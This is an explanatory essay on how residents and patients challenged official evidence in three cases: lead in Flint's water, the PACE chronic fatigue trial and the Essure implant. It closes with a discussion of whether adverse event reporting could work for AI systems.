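Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at Flint's Hurley Medical Center, looked at children's blood tests after a friend told her about the water. She first compared patients at her own clinic before and after the switch to the river. More of them had elevated lead afterwards, but there were too few children to be confident. She then obtained almost all the area's results, which Hurley's laboratory processed. Among children aged five and under living inside the city limits, the share with elevated blood lead had nearly doubled.

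She and other doctors announced this on 24 September 2015 and called for a return to Detroit's water. State officials told reporters that her numbers were wrong, but several days later rechecked their own data and found that she was right.

The city issued its first lead advisory on 25 September 2015 but did not tell people the water was unsafe to drink. Within days the county declared a public health emergency. According to Michigan Public's *Flint task force report says Gov. Snyder relied on bad information* (2016), the governor's office changed course in early October, when the two state departments finally acknowledged the problem. On 12 October the board overseeing the city's finances approved the switch back to Detroit's water, which was flowing again on 16 October. The state, the city and a local foundation provided $12 million to pay for the switch. President Obama declared a federal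 emergency on 16 January 2016.

Residents had complained for well over a year, yet the switch back came about three weeks after the doctors' announcement. This timing doesn't show that the blood tests succeeded where the water samples had failed, because Virginia Tech's results had been public for only a few weeks and the two findings supported each other. The blood tests did have some advantages, since they came from doctors, concerned harm to children, and could be checked against the state's own records. But the doctors were not working independently of the residents. Milbank Memorial Fund's *Citizen Scientists and the Lessons of Flint* argues that neither Hanna-Attisha nor Edwards could have done their work without the residents.

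People still dispute how badly the water harmed Flint's children. Hanna-Attisha measured the share of children whose blood lead was above a threshold, so her result did not show how much lead the average child had absorbed. Comparing two periods also cannot rule out other sources of lead, such as old paint, without further evidence. Worth-Nelson (2018) reported in a local magazine that doctors at Hurley had decided that year to call the city's children "lead-exposed" instead of "lead-poisoned". Edwards thought that some children had been poisoned, but that it was irresponsible to call the average child poisoned or permanently brain-damaged. Some residents took the new wording as a retraction, although the doctors had not withdrawn the finding about blood lead. Children described as "exposed" may still have been harmed, since federal health officials have identified no safe level of lead in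 children's blood.

### The dispute over later citizen science

Walters's team and Virginia Tech kept testing many of the same homes. By August 2017 the 90th percentile lead level had fallen to 7.9 ppb, which no longer differed from the official results, so the residents' sampling that had discredited the official figure two years earlier now supported the new one. Many people in Flint did not believe the water was safe, and officials had given them good reason for distrust.

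By then the allies of 2015 had fallen out. Early in 2016 the environmental group Water Defense, backed by the actor Mark Ruffalo, came to Flint with sponges it called WaterBugs. Its investigator, Scott Smith, warned residents about the dangers of showering. Edwards publicly called Ruffalo an "F-list scientist". In a 2019 journal article, Edwards and his colleague Siddhartha Roy argued that some activists and outside groups had used citizen science to promote unfounded theories. Roy complained that nobody oversees such projects, Carmody reports in *New study questions some of the citizen science projects*.

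Their technical objections were strong. Nobody had compared the sponges with a standard test, and a sponge floating in a bath can absorb chemicals from the air as well as the water. Water Defense also took samples from water heaters and outdoor taps, where lead collects and which people do not normally drink from. Such choices can exaggerate contamination, while the city's choices had understated it. Smith later acknowledged mistakes in his testing and his warnings.

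Edwards and Roy had weaker evidence when they linked those warnings to a 2016 outbreak of shigellosis, a bacterial gut infection that spreads easily when people wash less. They conceded that they could not prove the link, but cited a federal survey as showing that nearly 80% of Flint residents had changed their bathing habits. A reader pointed out that the survey covered only people with rashes. The journal then published an *Editor's Note* with a corrected paragraph. Two independent reviewers upheld the article's conclusions but found the original wording confusing.

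The correction matters more than that verdict implies. The original paragraph named media reports and health concerns as the main motives, and the corrected one added the residents' own symptoms. People with rashes have an obvious reason to bathe differently, so the survey cannot show what the rest of the city did. The other evidence was a follow-up survey of 24 people with shigellosis, of whom 52%, or about a dozen, had changed their habits. The warnings may have contributed to the outbreak, but these figures are too weak to show whether they did.

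Other residents objected to how Edwards treated them. In May 2018 a group published an open letter asking where they could file a complaint against him. They accused him of claiming to speak for Flint, of attacking other researchers residents had turned to for help, and of portraying residents as "dumb, dirty" and easily misled. They pointed out that they had discovered the contamination months before he arrived. Ben Pauli, a Kettering University professor who had worked closely with the activists, said Edwards always blamed such complaints on a few unreasonable people.

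Edwards told Worth-Nelson that he would have signed the letter if even a fraction of it were true. He called the campaign an attack on expertise, led by academics who were not engineers. His team answered the letter point by point on its website, Flint Water Study (2018). Residents were also divided, with Walters continuing to work with Edwards while Melissa Mays, who had founded a campaign group with Walters, signed the letter.

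The quarrel was partly about what to measure. One person involved told Worth-Nelson that for the activists Flint "was never about lead" but about bad water, and that Edwards had made it about lead. This objection has some merit, because even an honestly reported lead figure would not have revealed the outbreak of Legionnaires' disease that killed at least 12 people while Flint was using the river. The disease is a form of pneumonia caused by bacteria that grow in water systems. However, Edwards's team also studied the outbreak, and it published work linking it to the river water before the rival researchers he later attacked did.

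In *Citizen Science and Scientific Authority*, Mayes uses the Virginia Tech team's account of Flint to argue that credentialed experts have great power to decide which citizen science counts as legitimate. The team needed some of that power to explain why a sponge is a bad test for lead, but that power gave Edwards no special standing to say what residents wanted or whom they should trust.

In 2018 he sued Mays and two other critics for $3 million, alleging that they had conspired to damage his reputation. Mays's lawyer accused him of using the journal article to argue his case, though the article disclosed the lawsuit and Roy denied the charge. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2019, finding that the critics' statements were constitutionally protected opinion (Associated Press, *Federal judge dismisses water researcher's defamation lawsuit*, 2019). The judge therefore did not have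 to decide whether their criticism was fair.

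## The PACE trial: patients who recalculated a published recovery rate

The patients who challenged the PACE trial obtained its data from the university that held it and recalculated the recovery rate, using a definition of recovery that the researchers had published in advance and later replaced. Unlike the residents who sampled Flint's water, they took no measurements of their own.

The trial concerned chronic fatigue syndrome, a disabling illness of unknown cause. Patients have severe fatigue that rest does not relieve and activity makes worse, often with pain and poor concentration. Some researchers regard myalgic encephalomyelitis (ME) as the same illness and others as a separate one, so many people write ME/CFS. In 2007 NICE, the body that issues treatment guidance for the health service in England, recommended two therapies for it. Patient groups' surveys had found that both sometimes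 made people worse, but the published trials, all small, had found little or no harm.

### Four treatments and two questionnaires

PACE was meant to settle the matter. Between 2005 and 2008 it recruited 641 patients at six British clinics and assigned them at random to four groups. All of them saw a specialist doctor, and one group received nothing more. The other three groups were also offered up to 15 sessions of therapy:

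- Cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT) rests on the theory that fear and avoidance of activity help to keep patients ill. Therapists encouraged patients to test those fears and gradually do more.
- Graded exercise therapy (GET) assumes that patients have lost fitness through inactivity. Patients and therapists agreed on a starting level of exercise and increased it in steps.
- Adaptive pacing therapy treats the illness as a disease that changes in behaviour cannot reverse. Patients learned to stay within a limited supply of energy.

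Patients' representatives were involved in the trial at this stage. The charity Action for ME helped to develop the pacing arm, and its chief executive sat on the trial's management committee, according to the trial team's own history, *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial*.

The two main outcomes were fatigue and physical function, which patients rated themselves in questionnaires. *Comparison of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise therapy* (White, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2011) reported the results after a year. Compared with specialist care alone, fatigue was 3.4 points lower after CBT and 3.2 points lower after GET, on a scale of 0 to 33. Physical function was 7.1 points higher after CBT and 9.4 points higher after GET, on a scale of 0 to 100. The team had set the smallest clinically useful difference at 2 points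 for fatigue and 8 points for physical function, so CBT fell slightly short on physical function. Pacing did no better than specialist care alone.

About 60% of patients given CBT or GET improved on both questionnaires, but so did 45% of those given specialist care alone. Scores for both fatigue and function were "within normal ranges" for 30% of patients after CBT, 28% after GET and about 15% after pacing or specialist care alone. Trudie Chalder, one of the investigators, told The Guardian (*PACE study results*, 2011) that twice as many people on CBT and GET "got back to normal". Two years later, *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* (White, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2013) reported recovery rates of 22% for both CBT and GET, 8% for pacing and 7% for specialist care alone.

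### Ill enough to enter, well enough to recover

*Protocol for the PACE trial* (White, Sharpe and colleagues, 2007) defined recovery as meeting four criteria. The team's 2013 paper relaxed all four.

| Criterion | Protocol, 2007 | Recovery paper, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical function (0 to 100, higher is better) | 85 or more | 60 or more |
| Fatigue | At most 3 of 11 symptoms worse than usual | 18 or less on the 33-point scale |
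| Patient's rating of overall health | "Very much better" | "Much better" or "very much better" |
| Diagnosis | Meets none of three definitions of the illness | Does not meet the definition used for entry |

The physical function scale has ten questions about activities such as walking 100 metres. Patients answer whether their health limits them in each activity a lot, a little or not at all, which adds 0, 5 or 10 points. To join the trial, a patient had to score 65 or less. A patient who scored 60 or 65 at entry was therefore disabled enough to take part but already met the new recovery threshold for physical function.

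The fatigue scores overlapped too. To enter the trial, a patient had to report that at least six of eleven symptoms were worse than usual. Under the later scoring, each symptom scored 1 if it was no worse than usual, 2 if it was worse and 3 if it was much worse. A patient with six symptoms worse than usual and five unchanged would score 17, within the "normal range" of 18 or less.

The diagnosis criterion prevented anyone who still met both entry thresholds from counting as recovered, but it was a weak safeguard. Suppose a patient enters with a physical function score of 65 and six symptoms worse than usual. A year later the score has dropped to 60, one symptom has returned to its usual level, and the patient feels "much better" overall. That patient meets every criterion for recovery, despite being slightly more disabled than at the start. This example doesn't show that many of the 22% were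 like this. The "normal range" figures in the 2011 paper had no such safeguard, so a patient could be within both ranges on the day of entry.

The team wrote that a threshold of 85 would leave about half the working-age population outside the normal range, so they set it at 60 by subtracting one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) from 84, the average for English adults. This method suits scores that spread evenly around the average. But most healthy people score close to 100 on this scale, and a minority of old or sick people pull the average down, so an average of 84 doesn't mean that half the population scores below 85. The team's own protocol had put one standard deviation below the average at about 70. At the end of the trial, the average score after either CBT or GET was about 58, which was still low enough to qualify for entry.

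Patients could see the problem because the protocol was public. In June, *Professor Malcolm Hooper's Further Concerns About the PACE Trial Article* (Williams, 2011) pointed out that the same scores could qualify a participant as impaired at entry and as normal at the end. The Liverpool ME Support Group questioned the "normal" fatigue score in one of several letters about the trial that the ME Association put online. But patients could not use the published averages to work out how many participants had recovered under the original definition, because that required each participant's scores.

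### Five years of information requests

Queen Mary University of London held the data and, as a public authority, is subject to Britain's Freedom of Information Act. By 2018 it had counted 62 communications about PACE, containing more than 200 separate requests. Some succeeded, but most early requests for the most useful material failed. Robert Courtney asked how many patients had deteriorated under each treatment, and in 2013 a tribunal accepted the university's answer that it intended to publish more results later. The same year the First-tier Tribunal (2013), which hears appeals about such refusals, rejected another patient-campaign request, for the minutes of the trial's committees. Someone else asked when the recovery criteria had changed. The university called the request vexatious, and the Information Commissioner agreed in *Queen Mary University of London* (2015).

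In March 2014 Alem Matthees, a patient in Australia, asked the university for a spreadsheet with one row for each participant and no names. The university refused. In October 2015 the Commissioner issued another notice with the same title, ICO's *Queen Mary University of London* (2015), ordering the university to release the data. The university appealed. *University ordered to disclose clinical trial data to a third party*, by the law firm CMS, summarizes its three main arguments and the tribunal's answers.

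The university first argued that a "motivated intruder" might work out who the participants were. The tribunal replied that the spreadsheet contained no details such as sex or ethnicity, and that an intruder would probably need help from a medical professional willing to break the law. The university also argued that disclosure would breach medical confidentiality, but the tribunal rejected this because nobody could realistically identify the patients. Finally, the university relied on an exemption for continuing research. That exemption had become law only after Matthees made his request, and the tribunal saw no reason to apply it retrospectively.

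The tribunal ruled for Matthees by a majority in August 2016. He won partly because he made his request before the research exemption applied. A university could now use that exemption to refuse a similar request about a trial whose team was still publishing.

### What the released data showed

Matthees and Courtney co-wrote the reanalysis with five others, including a psychologist, a biostatistician and Tom Kindlon of the Irish ME/CFS Association. *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues, 2018) applies the protocol's definition of recovery to the released scores. It gives recovery rates for patients with complete data, as in the 2013 paper, and for everyone assigned to a treatment, counting patients with missing data as not recovered.

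| Added to specialist care | Published in 2013 | Protocol definition, complete data | Protocol definition, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBT | 22% | 8% | 7% |
| GET | 22% | 5% | 4% |
| Adaptive pacing | 8% | – | – |
| Nothing | 7% | 3% | 3% |

They included the pacing group in their overall tests but gave no separate figure for it. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. The released data covered only one of the protocol's three definitions of the illness, so the calculation is an approximation. The authors estimated that applying the other two would remove at most three more recovered patients from each of the CBT and GET groups, and none from the group that received specialist care alone.

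The protocol had also defined "improvement", the trial's original main outcome, more strictly than the 2011 paper. Under the protocol's definition, 20% of patients improved with CBT and 21% with GET, compared with 10% with specialist care alone. The trial team had posted matching percentages on the university's website soon after the tribunal's order.

Wilshire and colleagues concluded that these differences were not statistically significant either, but their case is weaker here. The p-values were 0.015 for CBT and 0.010 for GET, both below the usual limit of 0.05. To correct for the six comparisons listed in the protocol, they divided that limit by six, which lowered it to 0.008. But the protocol didn't specify this correction. Under the protocol as written, both therapies would have counted as better than specialist care alone.

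### The trial team's defence

Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, replied that the correction should have been for two comparisons. That would set the significance threshold at 0.025, and both therapies would pass. However, their own 2011 paper had corrected for five comparisons, and with that correction GET just passes and CBT does not. This dispute is a weak reason to dismiss a doubling of the improvement rate, but the doubling is much smaller than the effect the team expected when they planned the trial. They had assumed that 60% of patients would respond to CBT, 50% to GET and 10% to specialist care alone.

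The team had a fairly strong defence of its changes to the main outcomes. They replaced a yes-or-no measure of improvement with average scores on each questionnaire because combined measures are hard to interpret, and adopted the finer fatigue scoring because it detects smaller changes. They said that statisticians had advised the changes, that the trial's independent committees had approved them before anyone analysed the data, and that the Health Research Authority had later confirmed the timing. Wilshire and colleagues objected that the change came in May 2010, months after the last patient's assessment. Because patients and therapists knew who was receiving which treatment, the researchers could have formed an impression of the results by then, though there is no evidence that this influenced them.

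The change to the recovery criteria is harder to defend. The team said they had chosen the new criteria before doing the analysis, but Wilshire and colleagues found no published evidence that the steering committee had approved them. In their 2011 paper, White and colleagues had already applied two of the new thresholds, 60 for physical function and 18 for fatigue, to the trial's results, in an analysis they labelled post hoc. The number of patients in each group who met both thresholds was therefore public before the recovery paper appeared.

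Sharpe and colleagues argued that there is no agreed definition of recovery, that the original thresholds were very high, and that the new ones gave rates closer to those in earlier studies and to their clinical experience. They had tried several definitions, and each time more patients recovered with CBT and GET than with the other treatments. They said that even in the reanalysis, the recovery rate with these therapies was about twice as high as with the others. From the rounded figures, this is true of CBT but not of GET, which had a recovery rate of 4% against 3%. But they were right that such small numbers can hide a real difference. If the true rates were 7% and 3%, a trial with 160 patients per group would detect the difference less than half the time.

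A separate dispute is whether patients improved at all or only rated themselves as better. Wilshire and colleagues cite a review of trials in other illnesses in which patients who knew their treatment reported much more improvement than patients who did not. The patient manuals described CBT and GET as effective but did not say this about pacing. Objective measures mostly showed no benefit. Patients given GET could walk about 30 metres farther in six minutes than those given specialist care alone, but they were no fitter. Neither CBT nor GET reduced days lost from work or the share of patients on disability benefits.

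The pacing group is the best reply to the objection that hope and attention produced the results. Before treatment began, patients had more confidence in pacing than in CBT and about as much as in GET, and the pacing group spent as much time with a therapist as the other two. Yet pacing did no better than medical care from a doctor alone. Sharpe and colleagues also point to other trials with similar findings. But comparing patients' expectations before treatment cannot rule out an effect of what therapists told them over the following months.

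Arithmetic confirms that the entry and recovery thresholds overlap and that recovery rates were low under the protocol's definition. The two sides disagree about whether the protocol should have been binding. Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Response*, describe it as a contract and contend that the trial team treated it as a preliminary plan. Researchers can have good reasons to improve a plan, but the claim that over a fifth of patients recovered depends on a definition that few patients would recognise as recovery. The smaller claim, that CBT and GET moderately improved how patients rated their fatigue and function after a year, still holds after the recalculation, though the value of those ratings is a matter of judgement.

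### Complaints of harassment

The researchers said that campaigners had harassed them through abuse on social media and the volume of information requests. Some of the hostility was real. Richard Smith, a former editor of The BMJ, recalled a caller telling his wife that "something horrible" would happen to him unless he changed his position on ME. Smith still thought that refusing to release the PACE data was a serious mistake. In 2019 Michael Sharpe, one of the trial's leaders, announced he was leaving the field because of abuse.

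Campaigners replied that the university exaggerated these complaints to discredit its critics. In the Matthees case, the tribunal found that the university's expert witness had "grossly exaggerated" the behaviour of activists, and that the only actual evidence was that someone had heckled Chalder at a seminar. John Peters, another patient, later asked for the number of recorded incidents of harassment. The university refused this as vexatious too, and he lost his appeal. The First-tier Tribunal said in its 2019 decision that neither the claim of harassment nor the counterclaim was "wholly without substance".

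The complaints made it easier to refuse a question about a threshold, though they were no answer to it. The law directs officials to consider a request's burden and context as well as its merits, so they could treat a patient with a precise question about the recovery criteria as part of a campaign. Researchers had no simple way to tell which of 62 communications came from someone who would check the figures competently.

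### The 2021 guideline

NICE published a new guideline in October 2021, two months late because medical bodies objected. NICE told doctors not to offer GET or any other programme of fixed increases in exercise. They could still offer CBT to help patients cope with the illness, but not as a cure. In place of GET, NICE recommended energy management, in which patients plan their activity to stay within their limits.

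NICE decided mainly on grounds other than the recalculated recovery rate. Its reviewers rated the trial evidence for both therapies as low or very low in quality, largely because patients knew which treatment they were receiving and rated their own progress. The guideline also required a diagnosis to include post-exertional malaise, a worsening of symptoms after even slight effort. Many trials, including PACE, had admitted patients without it. The committee gave weight to patients' accounts of harm from GET, and such accounts had conflicted with the trials before PACE began.

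In 2023 Peter White, who had led PACE, and dozens of other researchers published objections to NICE's guideline in the *Journal of Neurology, Neurosurgery & Psychiatry*. They argued that NICE had marked down good trials by changing the definition of the illness, had preferred surveys to trials as evidence of harm, and had wrongly described GET as a programme of fixed increases. NICE defended the guideline in the same journal, saying it resulted from a thorough review.

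PACE gives the objectors some support. Its exercise plans were negotiated with each patient. About half of its participants met a definition of ME that requires fatigue after exertion, and their results were much the same as everyone else's. Serious reactions that the trial's independent assessors attributed to treatment were equally rare with GET and with specialist care alone, although more GET patients had a serious adverse event of any kind (8% against 4%). Sharpe and colleagues suggest that patients who reported harm in surveys may have had poorly delivered therapy outside trials. If so, the trial and the surveys could both be right, but patients whose local clinics delivered the therapy poorly could still be harmed.

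The objectors also complained that NICE had no good trial evidence for energy management. The most similar treatment in PACE was adaptive pacing, which patients' representatives had helped design and which did no better than seeing the doctor.

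## Essure: patients' injury reports and the US device regulator

Anyone in the United States who thinks a medical device has injured them can report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that approves devices for sale. Women who received Essure, a sterilisation implant, could therefore report problems from the day the FDA approved it in 2002. The agency did not hold a public hearing on their complaints until 2015. It had received 73,678 Essure reports by the end of 2024, according to FDA's *Problems Reported with Essure*, but still could not use them to calculate how many women the device had harmed.

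### How device reports reach the FDA

According to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, patients, carers and health professionals can voluntarily report problems through a programme called MedWatch. The legal duty to report falls mainly on manufacturers. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives a manufacturer 30 days to report after it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or five working days if the danger calls for urgent action. Manufacturers must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but they normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer.

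The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Each record describes the event and has codes for the device's fault and the patient's symptoms. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns readers not to calculate rates from these records or use them to compare devices. The records have the usual weaknesses of adverse event reports, including the lack of a count of how many people have each device.

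Doctors had carried out more than 750,000 Essure procedures worldwide by early 2013. The FDA had received 5,093 reports about the device by June 2015 and 73,678 by the end of 2024. These totals equal about 0.7% and almost 10% of the 750,000 procedures, but neither percentage is an estimate of the share of women harmed.

### Approval on one or two years of data

Essure consisted of two small metal coils. A doctor passed one into each fallopian tube through the cervix, without an incision and often without general anaesthetic. Fibres in the coils caused scar tissue to grow, which blocked the tubes over about three months.

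The manufacturer, Conceptus, which Bayer acquired in 2013, based its application mainly on two trials in which doctors attempted the procedure on 745 women. At approval, the smaller trial had two years of follow-up and the larger had one, according to the FDA's *Review of the Essure System for Hysteroscopic Sterilization* (2015). None of the 632 women who had relied on the coils for a year had become pregnant, and the FDA put the upper limit of the true pregnancy rate at 0.47%.

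The trials were much less informative about side effects, because neither had a comparison group. *Hysteroscopic sterilization with an essure* (Drury, Ukoha and colleagues, 2017) found seven relevant trials of the device, none of which randomly assigned women to Essure or another method.

Since the implant was permanent, the FDA required Conceptus to follow the women for five years. The company finished the follow-up in 2008 and added the results to the product's label, but the results did not appear in a medical journal until 2015 (Medical Xpress, 2015). About 30% of the women in the larger trial had dropped out by the end of the follow-up, and 98% of those who answered were satisfied.

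The larger trial also reported almost no persistent pelvic pain, but it counted pain as persistent only if a woman reported it at every visit. By this definition nobody had persistent pain after five years, even though 6% of the women had reported painful periods at more than one visit and 5% had repeatedly reported pelvic pain unconnected with periods, ovulation or sex. The measure therefore missed women whose pain recurred. Their reports don't show that Essure caused the pain, since 35% of the women in the trial had painful periods before they received it.

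Some participants later alleged that trial staff had recorded their answers inaccurately or altered them. The FDA checked more than 100,000 entries on the trial forms and found 268 changes (*Re-Evaluation of Case Report Forms Supporting the Initial Approval*, 2016). Of these, 94 favoured the device, 81 counted against it, and 93 did neither or were unclear. This is strong evidence against systematic doctoring of the forms. But the FDA did not have the original clinical records, so it could not check whether staff had written down the right answers in the first place.

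### The Facebook group and the rise in reports

Angie Firmalino started the Facebook group Essure Problems in 2011. One of her coils had moved out of the fallopian tube, lodged in her uterus and later shattered, and she wanted to know whether other women had similar complications, according to BuzzFeed News' *These Women Just Met With The FDA Chief*. The group began with 130 women and later passed 25,000, one of its founders told C-HIT, a Connecticut news service, in *Essure Contraceptive Under FDA Review After Public Outcry*. By 2018 it had more than 40,000 members, according to Sheffield's *The Controversy Over Essure Birth Control*.

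According to Refinery29 (2016), journalists noticed the group in 2013. Reports to the FDA rose sharply the same year. Most of the reports between 2013 and 2015 came from the women themselves, and many described events from earlier years. They suggest that women had previously not known where to report, or had not connected their symptoms with the implant. They don't show that the device had become more dangerous in 2013.

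From 2016, Bayer filed most of the reports, and lawsuits were a major reason. A manufacturer must file a report when it learns that its device may have caused a serious injury, so a legal claim against the company can lead to a report.

| Year | Reports about Essure | Share that cited litigation |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11,854 | 73% |
| 2018 | 6,000 | 73% |
| 2019 | 15,083 | 95% |
| 2020 | 16,086 | 91% |
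| 2021 | 3,701 | 63% |
| 2022 | 1,606 | 44% |
| 2023 | 3,626 | 76% |
| 2024 | 803 | 27% |

More than half of all the reports arrived after Bayer stopped selling Essure in the United States at the end of 2018. The yearly totals peaked when doctors could no longer implant the device, so they are not a reliable measure of harm and partly reflect the progress of court cases. Reports linked to lawsuits can still be true, and a woman with a perforated uterus has good reason to sue.

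Many individual reports were also hard to interpret. Some listed more than 20 symptoms, including fatigue, hair loss, headaches and depression, which are common in women without implants. There were also duplicates, because the FDA forwards each patient's report to the manufacturer, which may then file its own report on the same event. FDA staff usually cannot match the two. In 2015 the FDA had 11 reports of deaths, which described nine events. Five of the reports concerned the death of a fetus.

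Regulators in other countries told the FDA that they received fewer than 20 to 30 Essure reports a year on average. About 80% of the product's revenue came from the United States, which explains some of the difference between American and foreign report counts but probably not all of it. American publicity may also have encouraged women to blame the device for unrelated illnesses, or foreign reporting systems may have missed real injuries.

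### Evidence for and against the device

Better evidence came from comparisons with surgical sterilisation, in which a surgeon closes the fallopian tubes, usually through small cuts in the abdomen. Conover and colleagues, whose study the FDA summarised in its 2015 review, used insurance claims to find women who developed pelvic pain that needed repeated opioid prescriptions. The rates were almost the same, at 0.88% of 26,927 women with Essure or a similar implant and 0.93% of 44,948 women who had surgery. In French hospital data, unintended pregnancies were slightly less common after 39,169 Essure procedures (0.36%) than after surgery (0.46%).

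However, the insurance study by Conover and colleagues excluded women with a history of pelvic pain or opioid use. A study at an American university hospital, also in the FDA's review, found chronic pain in 4.2% of 458 women with Essure, and those who already had a chronic pain condition were six times as likely to report it. If that is right, the insurance study left out the women at greatest risk, and its reassuring result may not apply to them.

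A 2015 study in the medical journal The BMJ found that women with Essure were about ten times as likely as women sterilized surgically to need another operation because of complications. The risk for Essure patients was still only 2.4%, and the researchers did not call for a ban on the device, according to *Bayer’s female sterilization device may be less than permanent* (Duhaime-Ross, 2015).

The most direct comparison is a study the FDA ordered Bayer to carry out in 2016. Its first interim results, in July 2020, showed more chronic pelvic or abdominal pain, more abnormal bleeding and more further gynaecological surgery with Essure than with surgical sterilisation. Pregnancy rates were similar. These results support the patients' main complaints, though not necessarily the longer list of symptoms. They are not conclusive, because participants enrolled after years of bad publicity, which may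 have made some more likely to notice pain or to have the coils removed. So many also dropped out that the FDA temporarily rated the study's progress inadequate in October 2022.

Other research has been more favourable to the device. A study reported by Medical Xpress (2022) found that one complication, which people had come to expect because of anecdotes, was less common after Essure-type sterilisation than after surgery. Gariepy, one of the researchers, said the study was needed because there had been so little safety follow-up after the coils went on the market.

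### From the 2015 hearing to the end of sales

In 2013 the FDA reviewed Essure and concluded that it was an effective alternative to surgery, according to RAPS (2015), the news service of a professional society for regulatory specialists. But that year the agency also had the patient brochure changed to mention chronic pelvic pain and coils that moved out of place, both of which the instructions for doctors already covered.

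Two years later the regulator took the complaints to an advisory panel of outside experts. According to RAPS, it held the meeting because of complaints that the Facebook group had publicised. Women testified on 24 September 2015 that Essure had ruined their health. *More Limits for Bayers' Controversial Essure Device?*, in the trade magazine MD+DI, reports that the panel wanted to keep the device available for women who could not safely have surgery, such as those who cannot tolerate anaesthesia, but considered it less suitable for women with metal allergies, autoimmune disease or a history of abnormal bleeding.

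In February 2016 the FDA announced the comparative study, a boxed warning for the label and a checklist for doctors to go through with patients. It approved the new label that November. American sales fell by 70% after the boxed warning, according to the consumer group Public Citizen. Firmalino and other women thought the measures were failing and asked the FDA's commissioner to ban Essure. In April 2018 the agency limited sales to doctors who agreed to review the checklist with each patient and give her a chance to sign it.

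Three months later Bayer announced that it would stop selling Essure in the United States at the end of the year. Bayer cited "business reasons" in the title of its press release, which is listed in FDA's *Information for Patients and Health Care Providers*. The FDA never banned the device. The women's campaign probably contributed to the withdrawal by reducing demand, through both publicity and the warning it helped bring about.

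### Where a report can stop

An injury could influence a decision only after several people had acted on it, starting with the patient, who had to suspect that the device was causing her symptoms. One woman interviewed by KQED put most of her symptoms down to ageing until she missed a period in July 2012 and found the Facebook group. Until then, she did not think she had anything to report.

A patient who suspected the implant would normally tell her doctor, but many of the women said their doctors had dismissed their concerns. A doctor who took the concerns seriously still had no duty to report them, because the reporting rules for hospitals and clinics exclude physicians' offices, where doctors often implanted Essure.

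Complaints to the manufacturer did not always reach the FDA. FDA inspectors examined the 16,047 complaints about Essure that the company had received between January 2011 and mid-2013. The company had judged 183 of them, about 1%, to be reportable, and the inspectors concluded that its practices complied with the rules. The definition of a complaint covers any alleged defect in quality or performance, so most of the 16,047 may have been minor. But patients and outside researchers could not check, because the company sent only the 183 to the FDA.

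Some reports about medical devices reached the FDA without appearing in MAUDE. Under its alternative summary reporting programme, the agency allowed certain manufacturers to send periodic summaries of many events in place of individual reports. MAUDE may omit such reports from before June 2019, though the FDA now publishes them as separate data files. An archived January 2009 version of the FDA's *MAUDE Data (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database)* mentions the omission, but a doctor who looked up a device in MAUDE could not tell how many reports were missing. Since August 2018, some manufacturers have also been able to summarise malfunctions every quarter, and MAUDE records how many events each summary covers.

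In 2020, the FDA made a separate exception for Essure that let Bayer use spreadsheets to submit injuries described in social media posts. Bayer had been receiving these posts as evidence in the lawsuits since November 2016. The spreadsheets eventually listed 57,802 events, many of them possibly duplicates of earlier reports. Most of the posts with dates were from 2014 to 2016, so many women had described these problems in public more than three years before the company passed them on. The FDA had tried to find such posts itself in a trial of software that scanned social media between 2013 and 2015. The program picked out over 20,000 possible injuries from about 350,000 mentions of Essure, but that count included retweets and false alarms.

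Analysts at the FDA then had to find patterns among the several hundred thousand device reports that arrive each year. To count the women whose coils had been removed, they searched the Essure reports for word fragments such as "remov" and "hysterect". They read the 1,202 matching reports, and 452 described a removal. Of the women whose outcome was known, 176 had recovered or improved significantly and 20 had not. This was a good reason to investigate, but women who felt better after an operation may have been more likely to report it.

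It was impossible to tell from the reports how often problems occurred, so the FDA needed a study to judge the device's risks properly. It ordered the study more than two years after reports began to climb, and the first results came 18 months after US sales ended. Bayer could not enrol as many women as planned because sales had stopped. The FDA extended the follow-up from three years to five, which gives more information about each woman but does not make up for the smaller number of participants.

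### Applying the model to AI

Medical devices that use AI, such as software that detects tumours in scans, already come under the FDA's reporting rules. But MAUDE was designed for physical objects. It has fields for a device's lot number, its expiry date and whether the manufacturer got it back for examination, but no separate field for the software version or the scan it analysed. A tumour that the software missed may also go undiscovered for years, whereas a broken coil shows up on an X-ray. Even once the tumour is found, it is unclear whether missing it counts as a malfunction, since software that finds 95% of tumours misses one in twenty when it works as intended. The fault might be that it misses one in five in a particular group of patients, which no single report could reveal.

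In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues also propose adverse event reporting for general-purpose AI models. They argue that testers cannot foresee every use of these models, that companies know far more about the models' failures than regulators do, and that collecting reports costs less than licensing or auditing. Cost matters because the US government's AI safety institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while the AI company Anthropic received $4 billion from Amazon alone.

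After reviewing 11 existing reporting systems, they recommend that the law require developers to report a narrow set of severe events, while users and other businesses could report anything else voluntarily. Developers who reported promptly and honestly would get some protection from penalties. They base this on NASA's aviation reporting system, which shields pilots from some sanctions if they report their own mistakes. They also want regulators to publish anonymised data so that outside researchers can look for patterns.

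Essure supports the voluntary part of this plan, since women's own reports drew attention to the device when the manufacturer's had not. It gives less support to the mandatory part, because the manufacturer decided which of its 16,047 complaints counted as reportable events and forwarded 1% of them without breaking the rules. A duty to report actual events may leave companies less discretion than a duty to assess their own risks, as Gailmard and colleagues suggest, but it still leaves some. An AI company that receives millions of complaints would also have to decide which ones count as reportable, probably with software.

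A narrow definition of severe events would also exclude much of what Essure patients complained about. Fatigue or irregular bleeding is rarely an emergency for one woman, but it matters if a device causes it in thousands. Gailmard and colleagues defend starting with a narrow definition because too many minor reports could overwhelm a small agency, and the EU's AI Act likewise focuses on serious incidents. They acknowledge that this leaves out known problems such as bias. They propose reviewing the definition regularly and widening it as the agency gains experience, but an agency that receives only severe reports may not find out what it is missing.

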